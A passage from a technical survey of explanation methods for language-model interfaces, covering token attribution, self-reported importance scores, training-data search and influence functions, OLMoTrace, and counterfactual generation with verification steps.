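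### Using gradients

A language model turns each token into a vector, and the gradient measures how quickly the output changes as each number in that vector changes. *Input × gradient* multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products to give one score per token. This takes one forward and one backward pass, however long the text is.

Gradients are limited because they describe only the effect of very small changes. If a classifier is almost certain, a small change to "superb" may barely affect the probability, even though removing the word would flip the prediction.

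*Integrated Gradients* deals with this by adding up gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline x′, an input meant to contain no information, and runs in a straight line to the real input x:

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

At α = 0 the model receives the baseline, and at α = 1 it receives the real text. The scores have a property called *completeness*, which means that they sum to the change in output from the baseline:

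Σᵢ Aᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

For text, the baseline is often a row of all-zero vectors. If the film classifier gave this baseline a probability of 0.50, the scores for the review would sum to 0.40. If it gave a different baseline 0.70, the scores for the same review and prediction would sum to 0.20.

Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, sometimes poorly. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. The sum of the scores differed from the true change in output by 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. This was mainly because the model switched subnetworks along the path, which produces jumps that gradients do not capture. Keeping the choice of subnetworks fixed reduced the error to 17% at 200 steps. However, the size of the error was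 only weakly related to the quality of the ranking, which Nguyen tested by deleting the top tokens, so scores with a large error can still rank words usefully.

### Why correct methods disagree

In a simple example, a model computes f = x₁·x₂, where each input is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Both inputs are present, so the output is 1. The baseline is 0 for both inputs.

Deleting x₁ changes the output from 1 to 0, so x₁ scores 1, and the same is true of x₂. In Integrated Gradients, both inputs equal α along the path. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, which is α, and the integral of α from 0 to 1 is 0.5. Each input therefore scores 0.5, and the scores sum to 1, as completeness requires.

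Both results are correct. Deletion measures how the output changes when one input is removed and the other stays, while Integrated Gradients divides the total change between the two inputs.

A second model, f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂, outputs 1 if *either* input is present. The methods give these scores at the same point:

| Method | Both inputs needed (x₁·x₂) | Either input enough (x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂) |
|---|---|---|
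| Deletion | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Input × gradient | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| SHAP | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

SHAP and Integrated Gradients give these two models the same scores. Deletion gives them different scores, but when either input alone is enough for the prediction, it suggests that neither mattered. For example, if a review calls the acting both "superb" and "magnificent", removing either word might leave the prediction positive, so both would score about zero.

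Disagreement is also common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which method is correct until someone settles what to compare the input with and what counts as absent. They want researchers to report these choices along with the scores.

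Even after those choices, a method may not suit the user's purpose. As Nguyen recounts, Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than random guessing on some tasks, including finding out whether a model relies on a misleading feature. A suspicious user might open the chat to check for this kind of problem.

### Attention weights

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, compute *attention weights*, which set how much each token draws on every other token. The model has already calculated them, so showing them takes almost no extra computation.

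Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights explain anything. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights in their text models often correlated poorly with gradient scores, and they could often find very different weights that gave the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the learned weights are not meaningless just because other weights also work. The two papers disagree partly about whether an explanation has to be the only possible one.

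For an interface, the more practical problem is that attention often goes to tokens with little meaning. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, cite earlier work showing that language models attend heavily to the first tokens of the input, whatever they are. In a sample dialogue that Wang and colleagues published for LLMCheckup, the model answers that some players knelt to pray before a game because they "were religious". The ten tokens with the most attention include "religious" and "pray", but also the label "Prediction:" and "(4)", the number of an option the model did not choose.

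An interface can hide labels and punctuation from the list, which makes the list look more sensible but does not make the rest of the ranking more faithful.

### When the model writes text

A classifier has one output to explain. A generative model writes one token at a time, and the probability of its whole answer is a product:

p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

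Each output token has its own attributions, so the result is a table of scores. LLMCheckup shows it as a heat map, with the generated tokens along one side and the input tokens along the other. If the model replies to the film review with the single token "positive", the table has one column and can be read much like a classifier's scores.

Longer answers cause a new problem, because everything the model has written so far is also part of its input. Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help the model predict "noir", so they can get high scores even though a user who wants to know where "noir" came from is looking for "black".

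Nguyen used Integrated Gradients on 120 short factual questions to measure how much each part of the conversation contributed to the model's output. Tokens that only mark the format of the chat received 36% of the attribution, the model's own earlier tokens 29%, the user's question 25%, and the system prompt 10%.

A user could easily misread such scores. Suppose a model invents a fact in a summary, and the scores for the invented word fall mostly on the words just before it. The user might conclude that the source document did not contribute to the error. Nguyen calls this the *self-attribution fallacy*. To find which part of the document contributed, the interface should keep the earlier words in place and divide the attribution only among the document's tokens. When Nguyen did this for the 120 questions, nearly half of the top five prompt tokens changed.

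Because this correction keeps the earlier words fixed, it leaves out influence that passes through them. For example, a word in the prompt may affect the model's first sentence, which then affects the second. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes a method that traces this indirect influence. On two models with 8 billion parameters, adding it to five existing methods improved faithfulness in all 40 tests, by 11% on average.

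### Letting the interface choose a method

Unless the user requests a particular method, TalkToModel picks one itself. For each prediction it computes five candidate explanations, one with KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that uses regression) and four with LIME at different settings. It then ranks them by what Slack and colleagues call the *fudge score*.

If an explanation has found the right features, disturbing those features should change the prediction a lot. The fudge score measures the average change:

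Fudge(f, x, m) = (1/N) · Σₙ |f(x) − f(x + εₙ ⊙ m)|

Here m contains a 1 for each feature to disturb and a 0 for the others. The random noise εₙ has level σ = 0.05, and multiplying it by m (⊙) limits it to the chosen features. The system averages over N = 10,000 random draws. It can't add this kind of noise to categories such as "employed", so 30% of the time it replaces them with a random value from the same column.

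To score an explanation φ, the system disturbs its top feature, then its top two, and so on up to half of the d features, and adds the results:

Faith(φ) = Σₖ Fudge(f, x, top k features of φ), for k = 1, …, ⌊d/2⌋

The diabetes data has eight features, so this sum has four terms. Suppose one explanation ranks glucose first and age second, another reverses those two, and they agree on the rest. Adding noise to glucose alone changes the prediction by 0.04 on average, and adding it to age alone changes it by 0.01. The other three terms are the same, so the explanation that ranks glucose first scores 0.03 higher.

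If two explanations score within 0.01 of each other, TalkToModel picks the one whose top features change less when the input changes slightly.

This is better than asking a nurse to choose a kernel width, but it only ranks the candidates and doesn't establish that the top one is good. If all five miss the same interaction between features, the explanation the user gets will miss it too.

The formula also uses only the order of the features by the size of their scores and ignores the signs. An explanation with every sign reversed would get the same result, even though a user would conclude from it that high glucose lowers the predicted risk when it actually raises the risk.

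The small size of the noise is another weakness. In their user study, Slack and colleagues tested TalkToModel with a gradient-boosted tree, a model whose output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold. If the patient's glucose is well away from any threshold, the noise may not change the prediction, even if the prediction depends heavily on glucose.

A test that disturbs the input also favours methods that disturb it in the same way. Huang and colleagues saw this in their study of ChatGPT, where one test removed the top-ranked word and checked whether the prediction flipped. Deletion did best on this test, as expected, since it ranks words by how much removing them changes the prediction. It did not come first on any other test that could separate the methods. All of TalkToModel's candidates disturb the input, but a developer who added Integrated Gradients would have to consider this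 bias.

Edited text also looks unnatural. Deleting "thin" leaves "The plot is but the acting is superb", and adding noise to a word's vector produces a vector that matches no word. The model may react to this strangeness as well as to the missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution: the scores must predict what happens when someone edits the input, and the edited input must be of a kind the model saw in training. It argues that gradient methods fail the first condition and perturbation methods fail the second. One solution is to include masked text in training so that the model is used to gaps. For existing models, one option is ReAgent, a method included in the comparison in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which replaces each token with plausible alternatives. This keeps the text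 natural, but the alternatives may mean nearly the same thing as the original, as with "thin" and "dull".

InterroLang, with its single method, has nothing to choose between, and LLMCheckup leaves the choice to the user or a default.

### How faithful the scores are for language models

Most tests of token scores delete or reveal tokens in order of score and measure how quickly the output changes. Recent results are mixed and depend a good deal on what the researchers compared the scores with.

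Nguyen compared Integrated Gradients' ranking of input tokens with a random order. The ranking did better for 91% of the generated tokens when the test deleted the top-ranked input tokens, and for 78% when it started with all input tokens hidden and revealed the top-ranked ones. The scores are therefore informative, though a random order is easy to beat.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) used a more practical test on 60 mistakes by language models. It looked for the tokens that made a model prefer its wrong output to an alternative, then changed them to see whether the mistake went away. Two methods based on *relevance propagation*, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, found a fix every time, changing only about two tokens on average. Plain gradients failed in some cases. LLMCheckup's four methods do not include relevance propagation.

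Kamp and colleagues trained two small language models, BERT and ModernBERT, on strings of 20 tokens with random labels. Because the labels were random, no position or type of token should have ranked as most important more often than chance. Yet all six attribution methods they tested consistently favoured some positions or types of token. On strings of full stops and commas, plain gradients on ModernBERT strongly favoured the first token, and Integrated Gradients favoured full stops. Some of this bias comes from the models and some from the methods. The method that differed most from the others was also the most biased, which gives a developer some reason to distrust an outlier. The size of the bias may differ in the much larger models behind current chatbots.

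One method can also give different rankings for the same output. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to a token's probability, log-probability and logit (the raw score that the model converts to a probability), and the rank correlations between the results were only 0.47 to 0.62. All three describe the model's preference for the same token, and few users would think to ask which one the interface had used.

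The tests can favour particular methods too. In some of them, a token's score determines how much of that token remains in the text. A method that gives high scores to everything then keeps more of the text, so the model's output is less likely to change. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this by making every method keep the same expected amount of text. Even then, some methods are better at finding a few tokens that are enough to produce the output, while others are better at finding all the tokens that contribute. A developer needs to decide which of these the interface should show.

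### Asking the model for its own scores

With a closed model, the interface can't compute gradients, and LIME may require hundreds of paid calls. A cheaper option is to ask the model to rate the importance of each word.

Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to score the words in 100 sentences from film reviews. It gave each word a score from −1 to 1, along with its prediction for the sentence and its confidence. The scores did about as well as LIME's. For example, when ChatGPT made its prediction first, removing the words it had ranked highest lowered its confidence by 0.27 on average. The average drop was also 0.27 using LIME's rankings, and 0.20 using those from deletion.

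There are several reasons to doubt that this result supports the method, which costs almost nothing to use. The three methods got similar scores but often disagreed about which words mattered. Huang and colleagues suggest that the tests may have been too weak to tell good explanations from bad ones, or that all three methods may have been mediocre. The tests also relied on the confidence score that ChatGPT wrote, because the researchers had no access to its probabilities, and removing a single word often didn't change that score.

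The scores look more like human ratings than measurements. The sentences averaged 18 words, but ChatGPT used only three to six different values in each, mostly round numbers such as 0.5. The scores also depended on the prompt. In a review that praised a "wonderful portrait of a conflicted soldier", ChatGPT gave "conflicted" −0.5 when it scored the words before predicting and 0.8 when it predicted first, although both predictions were positive. Asking for scores also lowered accuracy, from 92% to 85% when the scores came first and to 88% when the prediction came first.

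This problem has not clearly gone away in newer models. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) found that when models matched database records, their self-reported scores were less faithful than computed ones.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, asked eleven frontier models an easier question. The models answered factual questions that came with a suggested answer from the user, then stated whether they had relied on the suggestion. To check these statements, the researchers asked each question four more times without the suggestion. When a model had originally given the suggested answer, they counted the suggestion as influential if the model repeated that answer at most once in the four runs, and as making no difference if it did so at least three times.

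The models' balanced accuracy, which averages their success rates on the two kinds of case, was between 0.50 and 0.66, where guessing would score 0.50. Nine of the models reported the suggestion's influence in only 1 to 31% of the cases where it had made a difference. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also reported an influence in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference. If models have this much trouble with a whole suggestion, there is little reason to trust them on the importance of single words.

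Training makes these reports more accurate. Zhou and colleagues trained models on the models' own answers, after correcting the statement about the suggestion to match the reruns. Balanced accuracy for the open model Qwen3-8B rose from 0.49 to 0.86. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar improvement on another task. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini chose between products on behalf of characters, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer, and then reported how heavily they had weighted each attribute. Their reports correlated at 0.46 and 0.40 with the weights that the researchers estimated from the models' choices. The correlations rose to 0.71 and 0.70 after the models were trained on accurate reports.

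The models may have stored facts about their own preferences without gaining any ability to observe how they make a decision, as *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out. A user might not mind if the reports are accurate, but stored facts could go out of date or fail to cover a new kind of question. Zhou and colleagues did find that training on user suggestions alone made their model worse at recognising other influences, such as the output of a search tool.

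### What a user may conclude from a highlighted word

Suppose that the chat highlights "superb". What this means depends on the method:

| Method | What a high score for "superb" means |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Removing "superb" from this review lowers the probability by this amount |
| LIME | Across many shortened versions, those with "superb" tend to get a higher probability |
| SHAP | Adding "superb" raises the probability, averaged over the orders of adding words |
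| Input × gradient | The output is sensitive to small changes in the vector for "superb" |
| Integrated Gradients | "Superb" gets a large share of the change from the baseline |
| Attention | The model drew heavily on the token "superb" at some point in its computation |
| Self-report | The model wrote a high number when asked about "superb" |

Only deletion gives a result that the user can check directly, by removing the word and running the model again. That result applies only to this review. It doesn't show that the classifier treats "superb" as praise for the acting, or that the word would have the same effect in "a superb waste of two hours". A low score doesn't show that a word is unimportant, because another word may support the same prediction.

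Feldhus and colleagues introduce InterroLang with a hate-speech example in which the token scored as most important is a punctuation mark. The classifier may depend on punctuation, which would be a serious fault, or the score may be misleading. InterroLang uses Integrated Gradients on BERT-type models, and Kamp and colleagues found that this method can favour punctuation marks even when they carry no information. Before reporting a bug, the user should delete the mark and see whether the prediction changes.

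## Finding similar examples in the data

Attribution scores describe one text at a time. A user may also want to see how other people labelled texts like it, and for that the interface runs a similarity search. The search works as follows:

1. A sentence encoder, a model trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors, turns each example in the dataset into a vector, called an *embedding*. The interface can do this once, in advance.
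2. The same encoder embeds the user's text.
3. The interface computes the *cosine similarity* between the user's text and every stored example, and returns the examples with the highest scores.

Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two vectors, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

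Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, which rarely have a clear meaning. Suppose instead that there are only two, one for how much a review discusses the acting and one for how favourable it is. The film review from the earlier examples is (3, 4), and "A thin story, superbly acted" is (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, so their similarity is (3·4 + 4·3) / (5·5) = 0.96. "The best film of the year", at (0, 2), scores 0.80, and "The acting is dreadful", at (4, −3), scores 0.

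If the classifier predicts positive but people labelled four of the five nearest reviews negative, the prediction is worth checking. If a near-copy of the review has the opposite label, someone may have labelled it wrongly. If even the nearest example is far away, the review is unlike anything in the dataset, so the classifier's accuracy on that dataset is a poor guide to this prediction. Typical distances depend on the encoder, so the interface should also show how close neighbours usually are.

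### The encoder decides what is similar

InterroLang's embeddings come from a separate encoder and not from the classifier, and the choice of encoder can change the ranking. Suppose a second encoder pays less attention to tone and makes the "favourable" number a quarter as large:

| Stored review | Similarity, first encoder | Similarity, second encoder |
|---|---|---|
| "A thin story, superbly acted" | 0.96 | 0.99 |
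| "The best film of the year" | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| "The acting is dreadful" | 0.00 | 0.87 |

With the second encoder, a scathing review becomes the second-nearest neighbour of a favourable one. The search does not use the classifier, so this result does not show that the classifier confuses praise with criticism, although a user might think it does.

A developer with access to the weights can avoid this by using vectors from inside the model being explained, but those neighbours may still have had no influence on the prediction. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. Searching for those documents by comparing the model's final-layer vectors worked poorly in every setting.

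### Similarity and influence

A similar example can have influenced a prediction only if the model was trained on it. Feldhus and colleagues describe InterroLang's search as returning training examples, but for yes/no questions and hate speech, users explore validation sets, which developers normally keep out of training. LLMCheckup searches the dataset loaded for the task, such as a set of commonsense questions, not the huge collection of text its language models learned from.

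*Influence functions*, the costly method that InterroLang's search replaces, estimate how a model's output would change if its developers removed one training example and trained it again. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, z′ is the text the user is asking about, and L is the loss, a measure of the model's error. The gradient ∇L(z) gives the rate at which the error on z changes with each of the model's weights. The Hessian, H, describes how these gradients, averaged over the training data, change as the weights change. A positive score means the model would probably do worse on z′ if it had been trained without z.

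For example, if a model with a single weight θ learns from the values 1, 2 and 6 with the loss ½(θ − z)², θ settles at their mean, 3. Without the 6, it would settle at 1.5. The influence function estimates this new value without retraining the model. It divides the gradient for the removed example (3 − 6 = −3) by the curvature (1) and the number of examples (3), then adds the result to θ. The estimate is 2, which gets the direction of the change right but underestimates its size.

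H has an entry for every pair of weights, so for a language model with 7 billion weights it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Practical methods approximate H with smaller matrices or leave it out, but they still need a gradient for every training example they score. The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of neural networks. It can miss the effect of a group of examples because it considers them one at a time. If the model can learn the same thing from any of ten reviews, removing one of them changes very little, just as deleting "superb" changes little when "magnificent" is still there.

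Checking the estimates directly also takes a lot of computation. Training involves chance, so researchers have to repeat each run to separate the effect of an example from noise. *LoRIF* (2026), which proposes a more efficient way to compute influence, used 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of removing 50 examples.

InterroLang's users had mixed opinions of the similar examples it found through similarity search. Ten students who worked as research assistants at the developers' institute rated each reply as positive or negative. For similar examples, 53.6% of the ratings were positive for correctness, 45.6% for helpfulness and 62.5% for satisfaction. Feature attribution scored slightly lower on helpfulness, at 42.3%, but with ten participants that difference means little. The participants also had no way of knowing whether the examples influenced the model, so their correctness ratings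 aren't evidence either way.

### Tracing a reply to its training text

In April 2025, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes the training data for its Olmo language models, added a tool called OLMoTrace to its public chat site. When a user clicks a button under the model's reply, the tool highlights passages in the reply that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report in *OLMoTrace* that the tool searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of the model's training data.

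OLMoTrace first finds the longest match in the data starting at each point in the reply. Most matches are ordinary phrases, so it multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain rare words. For a reply of 458 tokens, it keeps 23 matches. It then fetches up to ten documents for each match and ranks them with BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones.

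The search is fast because Ai2 sorted every position in the training text in advance, alphabetically by the text that starts there, so the tool can look up a passage the way a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. On 98 test conversations, the search took an average of 4.46 seconds per reply. The tool runs without graphics processors but needs 40 terabytes of fast disk storage.

A match can help trace a model's error to its source. Liu (2025), in *Going beyond open data*, describes an Olmo model that gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its main training data ended in December 2022. Using OLMoTrace, Ai2 found the false date in examples from a later stage of training, and it removed such dates from the data for its next, larger model. The match is good evidence that the error came from those examples, because the model is very unlikely to have produced that particular date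 without seeing it in training.

Most matches are weaker evidence. GPT-4o, which the team used as a judge, rated the first displayed document as relevant to the conversation in 63% of cases. Even a relevant document may not have affected the reply, and Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the reply or citations for it. The model may have learned a common phrase from thousands of other pages, or a fact from paraphrases that OLMoTrace cannot match.

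Small changes in wording also hide real sources. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a preliminary test on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower on a measure of how highly it ranked the true source, because each renamed variable split a match in two.

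### Removing the retrieved text

Removing retrieved documents and training the model again directly tests whether they mattered. Yu and colleagues did this on a benchmark of factual questions. When they removed the largest number of documents they tried, accuracy fell by 30% using the ranking from an influence method called EK-FAC, but by only 8% using the ranking from TRAK and 7% using the one from Grad-Dot.

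They traced part of the problem to the loss. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient of the standard loss is 1 − p times the gradient of the log-odds. A token that the model predicts with 99% confidence therefore counts for a hundredth as much as it would with log-odds, even if it states the fact. Using log-odds instead raised TRAK's drop in accuracy from 8% to 40%. For EK-FAC and Grad-Dot, the researchers also counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, and the drops rose to 46% and 23%. Retrieved documents can therefore matter a lot, but a poor method may return many that have little effect.

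The true sources of a fact are harder to find when many documents repeat it. In the experiment with invented facts, TRAK recovered about 90% of the sources when one document taught each fact and less than 10% when fifty did. EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. BM25, a word-search method, did well throughout because the questions and the documents contained the same unusual names. Influence methods need much more computing than word search, and the main comparison took about 2,400 GPU hours.

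Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. In cases that only the model trained on all the data got right, they checked whether influence functions pointed to the sentences withheld from the other model. For one pattern (we can say "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars"), up to 86% of the top ten results contained it. For facts, the best methods reached 35% on one collection of text and 26% on Wikipedia.

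Many of the other results were related to the fact without stating it. For the Wikipedia facts, 66% of the top sentences found by one method mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. This could mislead a user who expects a source, although such sentences may well have helped the model learn the answer.

A model's knowledge of some facts may not come from a small set of training examples. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every Wikipedia sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, and many that mentioned only one. The retrained model lost 261 facts, but it also correctly answered some questions that the model trained on the full text had got wrong. On facts with enough support in the original text, accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%.

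These models were far smaller than those behind current chatbots. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Riedl (2026) studied a larger one, Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights, and found the scores of single documents too noisy to show which kinds of text supported which abilities. Riedl instead added up the scores for 576 combinations of topic and format. Making the model unlearn high-scoring topics, such as literature for social reasoning, damaged the corresponding ability more than unlearning random documents from the same topics. An interface might therefore be better justified in naming the kinds of text that supported an answer than in displaying a single page as the source.

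### When the training data is closed

Outsiders can't use any of these methods to trace a reply to training data that the developer keeps private. OLMoTrace would have no text to search, and influence functions need a gradient for each document, which can't be computed without the document. Publishing the weights doesn't solve this, because they don't include a list of the training texts. The developer could run the search internally and show users the results, but outsiders couldn't check whether anything was missing.

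In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire, an interpretability company, investigated why a stage of Olmo 3's training had made the model more willing to help with harmful requests. That stage used pairs of answers, with one in each pair marked as better. Goodfire found pairs in which the answer marked as better was the one that complied with a harmful request. Because Ai2 had published the training data and recipe, along with intermediate versions of the model, Goodfire could then change the data and measure the effect.

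For a closed model, an interface can still search some other collection of text. Google's Gemini app, for example, can compare a reply with web search results. Liu and colleagues point out that these results change over time and differ from Gemini's training data. The search results may help a user check whether a claim is true, but they don't show where the model learned it.

A user who already suspects a particular source can test whether the model has memorised it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, measured how much of 200 books various models with public weights could reproduce. The amount varied widely, and in extreme cases a model could reproduce an entire book almost word for word. Reproducing a text at length is strong evidence that the model was trained on it, but a model that can't do so may still have been trained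 on the text.

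## Generating counterfactuals and verifying that they flip the prediction

Counterfactuals require neither the training data nor the model's weights. A user can test one by running the model on the edited text and seeing whether the prediction flips, which makes counterfactuals the easiest kind of explanation to check. Many systems still show users edits without testing them first.

### Definition and measures

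Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, define a counterfactual as the solution to a constrained minimisation:

x* = argmin d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the original text, x′ is an edited version, f gives the model's predicted label, and d measures how far apart two texts are. x* is the closest text that gets a different label. If there are more than two labels, the user may want a particular label y′, and the condition becomes f(x′) = y′.

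Changing "superb" to "dull" in the nine-word film review lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.20, which flips the label. Replacing the whole review with "I hated every minute of this film" would also flip the label, but because every word has changed, the user would learn only that the classifier can recognise a hostile review.

Researchers use four measures to tell good counterfactuals from bad ones. The *flip rate*, or validity, covers the constraint:

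Flip rate = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ′) ≠ f(xᵢ)]

The bracket equals 1 if the edit changed the prediction and 0 if it didn't. A system that proposes edits for 200 reviews and flips the prediction for 150 of them has a flip rate of 75%.

*Edit distance* is the usual choice for d. It counts the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Dividing that count by the length of the longer text gives a number between 0 and 1. Measured in words, the distance is 1/9 (about 0.11) for the "dull" edit and 1 for the full rewrite.

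*Semantic similarity* compares the embeddings of the two texts. It is harder to interpret, because a sentiment counterfactual is supposed to change the meaning. An encoder that is sensitive to tone may give the "dull" edit a low score because the edit changed the sentiment as intended.

The last measure is *fluency*. Deleting "superb" also flips the label with one edit, so it scores as well as the "dull" edit under the formula, even though it leaves a broken sentence. One automatic check uses a language model to compute how probable each text is and rejects edits that are much less probable than the original.

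None of these measures shows that a counterfactual is the *closest* one, because that would require testing every nearer text, and there are far too many in ordinary language.

### Adversarial examples and augmentation

The formula depends only on the model's prediction, so adversarial examples also satisfy it. Someone has to judge whether the correct label has also changed to distinguish them from counterfactuals.

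| Edit | Would people relabel the review? | Does the prediction change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" → "dull" | Yes | Yes | Counterfactual |
| "superb" → "dull" | Yes | No | Failed counterfactual; the model missed the change |
| "superb" → "excellent" | No | Yes | Adversarial example |
| "superb" → "excellent" | No | No | Augmentation |

*Augmentation* means making new examples that keep the original label, usually as extra training data. InterroLang does this by replacing 30% of the words with others that have similar embeddings, and LLMCheckup can prompt a language model for a paraphrase or swap in synonyms from a dictionary. Neither method guarantees that the new text keeps its label, so an interface that offers augmentation should also rerun the explained model on that text. If the prediction changes although the meaning hasn't, the new text is an adversarial example.

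A counterfactual used as an explanation has to flip the model's prediction, whereas one made for training data has to flip the true label, as Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Truth or Twist?*. They studied the second use and asked 90 people to label edited texts. These labels often differed from the models'. When Llama3-70B edited film reviews, it judged that about 86% of its edits had flipped the label, but people agreed for only 42% of a sample of 45. By contrast, Llama3-8B, editing news articles with a different method, recognised a change of topic in only about 36% of cases, while people saw a change in 87%. Even the best judge model differed from people by an average of 23 percentage points.

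People need to check the labels of counterfactuals used as training data. When a counterfactual is used to explain a model's prediction, only running that same model on it can confirm the flip. If a developer uses a second language model for this check, perhaps because it is cheaper to run, the interface will report the second model's predictions instead.

### Polyjuice

InterroLang generates its counterfactuals with Polyjuice (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021), a version of the small language model GPT-2 fine-tuned on 186,451 pairs of related sentences. Polyjuice lets a user choose one of eight kinds of edit, such as negation, deletion or a change of quantity, and mark where the edit should go with a blank. For "It is great for kids", Polyjuice might produce "It is not great for kids" or "It is great for no one".

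Polyjuice generates a varied set of edits without using the model being explained, and a separate step selects those that suit the purpose. As the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes, the edits become an explanation of a particular model only through this filtering. Many of the edits aren't meant to flip anything. Crowd workers labelled a selection of them, and 40 to 63% of these edits kept the original label, depending on the task.

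Polyjuice can be informative when its output is filtered well. Wu and colleagues gave 13 graduate students a model that decides whether two questions ask the same thing. For each example, the students saw attribution scores, wrote about six edits of their own, and saw the model's prediction for each edit. They then guessed the model's predictions on new edits, including some that the researchers had chosen because the attribution scores were misleading about their effect. The students were wrong on 45% of those chosen edits, barely better than chance. In one case, changing "a friend who is in depression" to "a woman who is in depression" flipped the prediction, although "friend" had a low score.

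Feldhus and colleagues report that Polyjuice, the counterfactual generator in InterroLang, often could not find an edit that flipped the label. Their ten student raters judged 40% of the counterfactual replies correct and 27% helpful, and were satisfied with 22%, the lowest figures for any operation on all three questions. Adversarial examples, which come from an algorithm that searches for a flip, were rated higher, at 62% correct and 40% helpful. These ratings cover only one generator on three tasks. They don't show that users dislike counterfactuals, since the replies often lacked an edit that flipped the label.

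Polyjuice also needs training pairs of original and edited sentences, which *TIGTEC* (2023) notes don't exist for every classification task. MiCE, another early generator, instead uses the labels of the task being explained. According to the survey *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (2022), MiCE hides part of the text, uses a fine-tuned T5 model to fill the gaps so that the text fits the opposite label, and searches for the right amount of text to hide. The search targets a flip from the start because MiCE keeps track of which replacements change the prediction most confidently.

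### Prompting a language model

Large language models can write counterfactuals from instructions alone. Wang and colleagues tested two ways of prompting them in *Truth or Twist?*. FIZLE asks the model to list the important words and then change them. For the film review, the model might list "thin" and "superb" and then replace "superb". FLARE asks the model to first name the underlying features of the text, such as the quality of the acting, then find the words that express them, and finally change those words as little as possible.

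The language model that writes the edit can have no connection to the classifier being explained. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, see little reason to think that counterfactuals from such a model represent the classifier, because the model has no insight into how the classifier works. They raise the same objection to earlier generators trained on edits written by people.

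Their objection is weaker if the interface runs every edit through the classifier, because a confirmed flip shows how the classifier behaves regardless of who or what proposed the edit. But the outside model can still miss important edits, since it will suggest changing words that matter to a normal reader, such as "superb". If the film classifier depends on the word "acting", the outside model may never suggest changing it, and the user will see only sensible flips and miss the fault.

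The third option is to ask the explained model itself to write the counterfactual. LLMCheckup does this by showing the model a few handwritten examples. Wang and colleagues evaluated LLMCheckup's parsing and augmentation, but not its counterfactuals. In principle, a model has an advantage in explaining itself, because the same weights produce both the prediction and the edit. Since 2024, researchers have tested several times whether models can use this advantage.

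### A procedure for the interface

Whatever writes the edits, an interface can protect its users by treating them as guesses:

1. Run the explained model on the original text and record the prediction.
2. Generate several candidate edits.
3. Run the explained model on each candidate in a fresh context, using the same prompt as in step 1 and nothing from the chat.
4. Reject every candidate that doesn't change the prediction.
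5. Shorten the survivors by undoing one change at a time, and keep each change undone if the prediction stays flipped.
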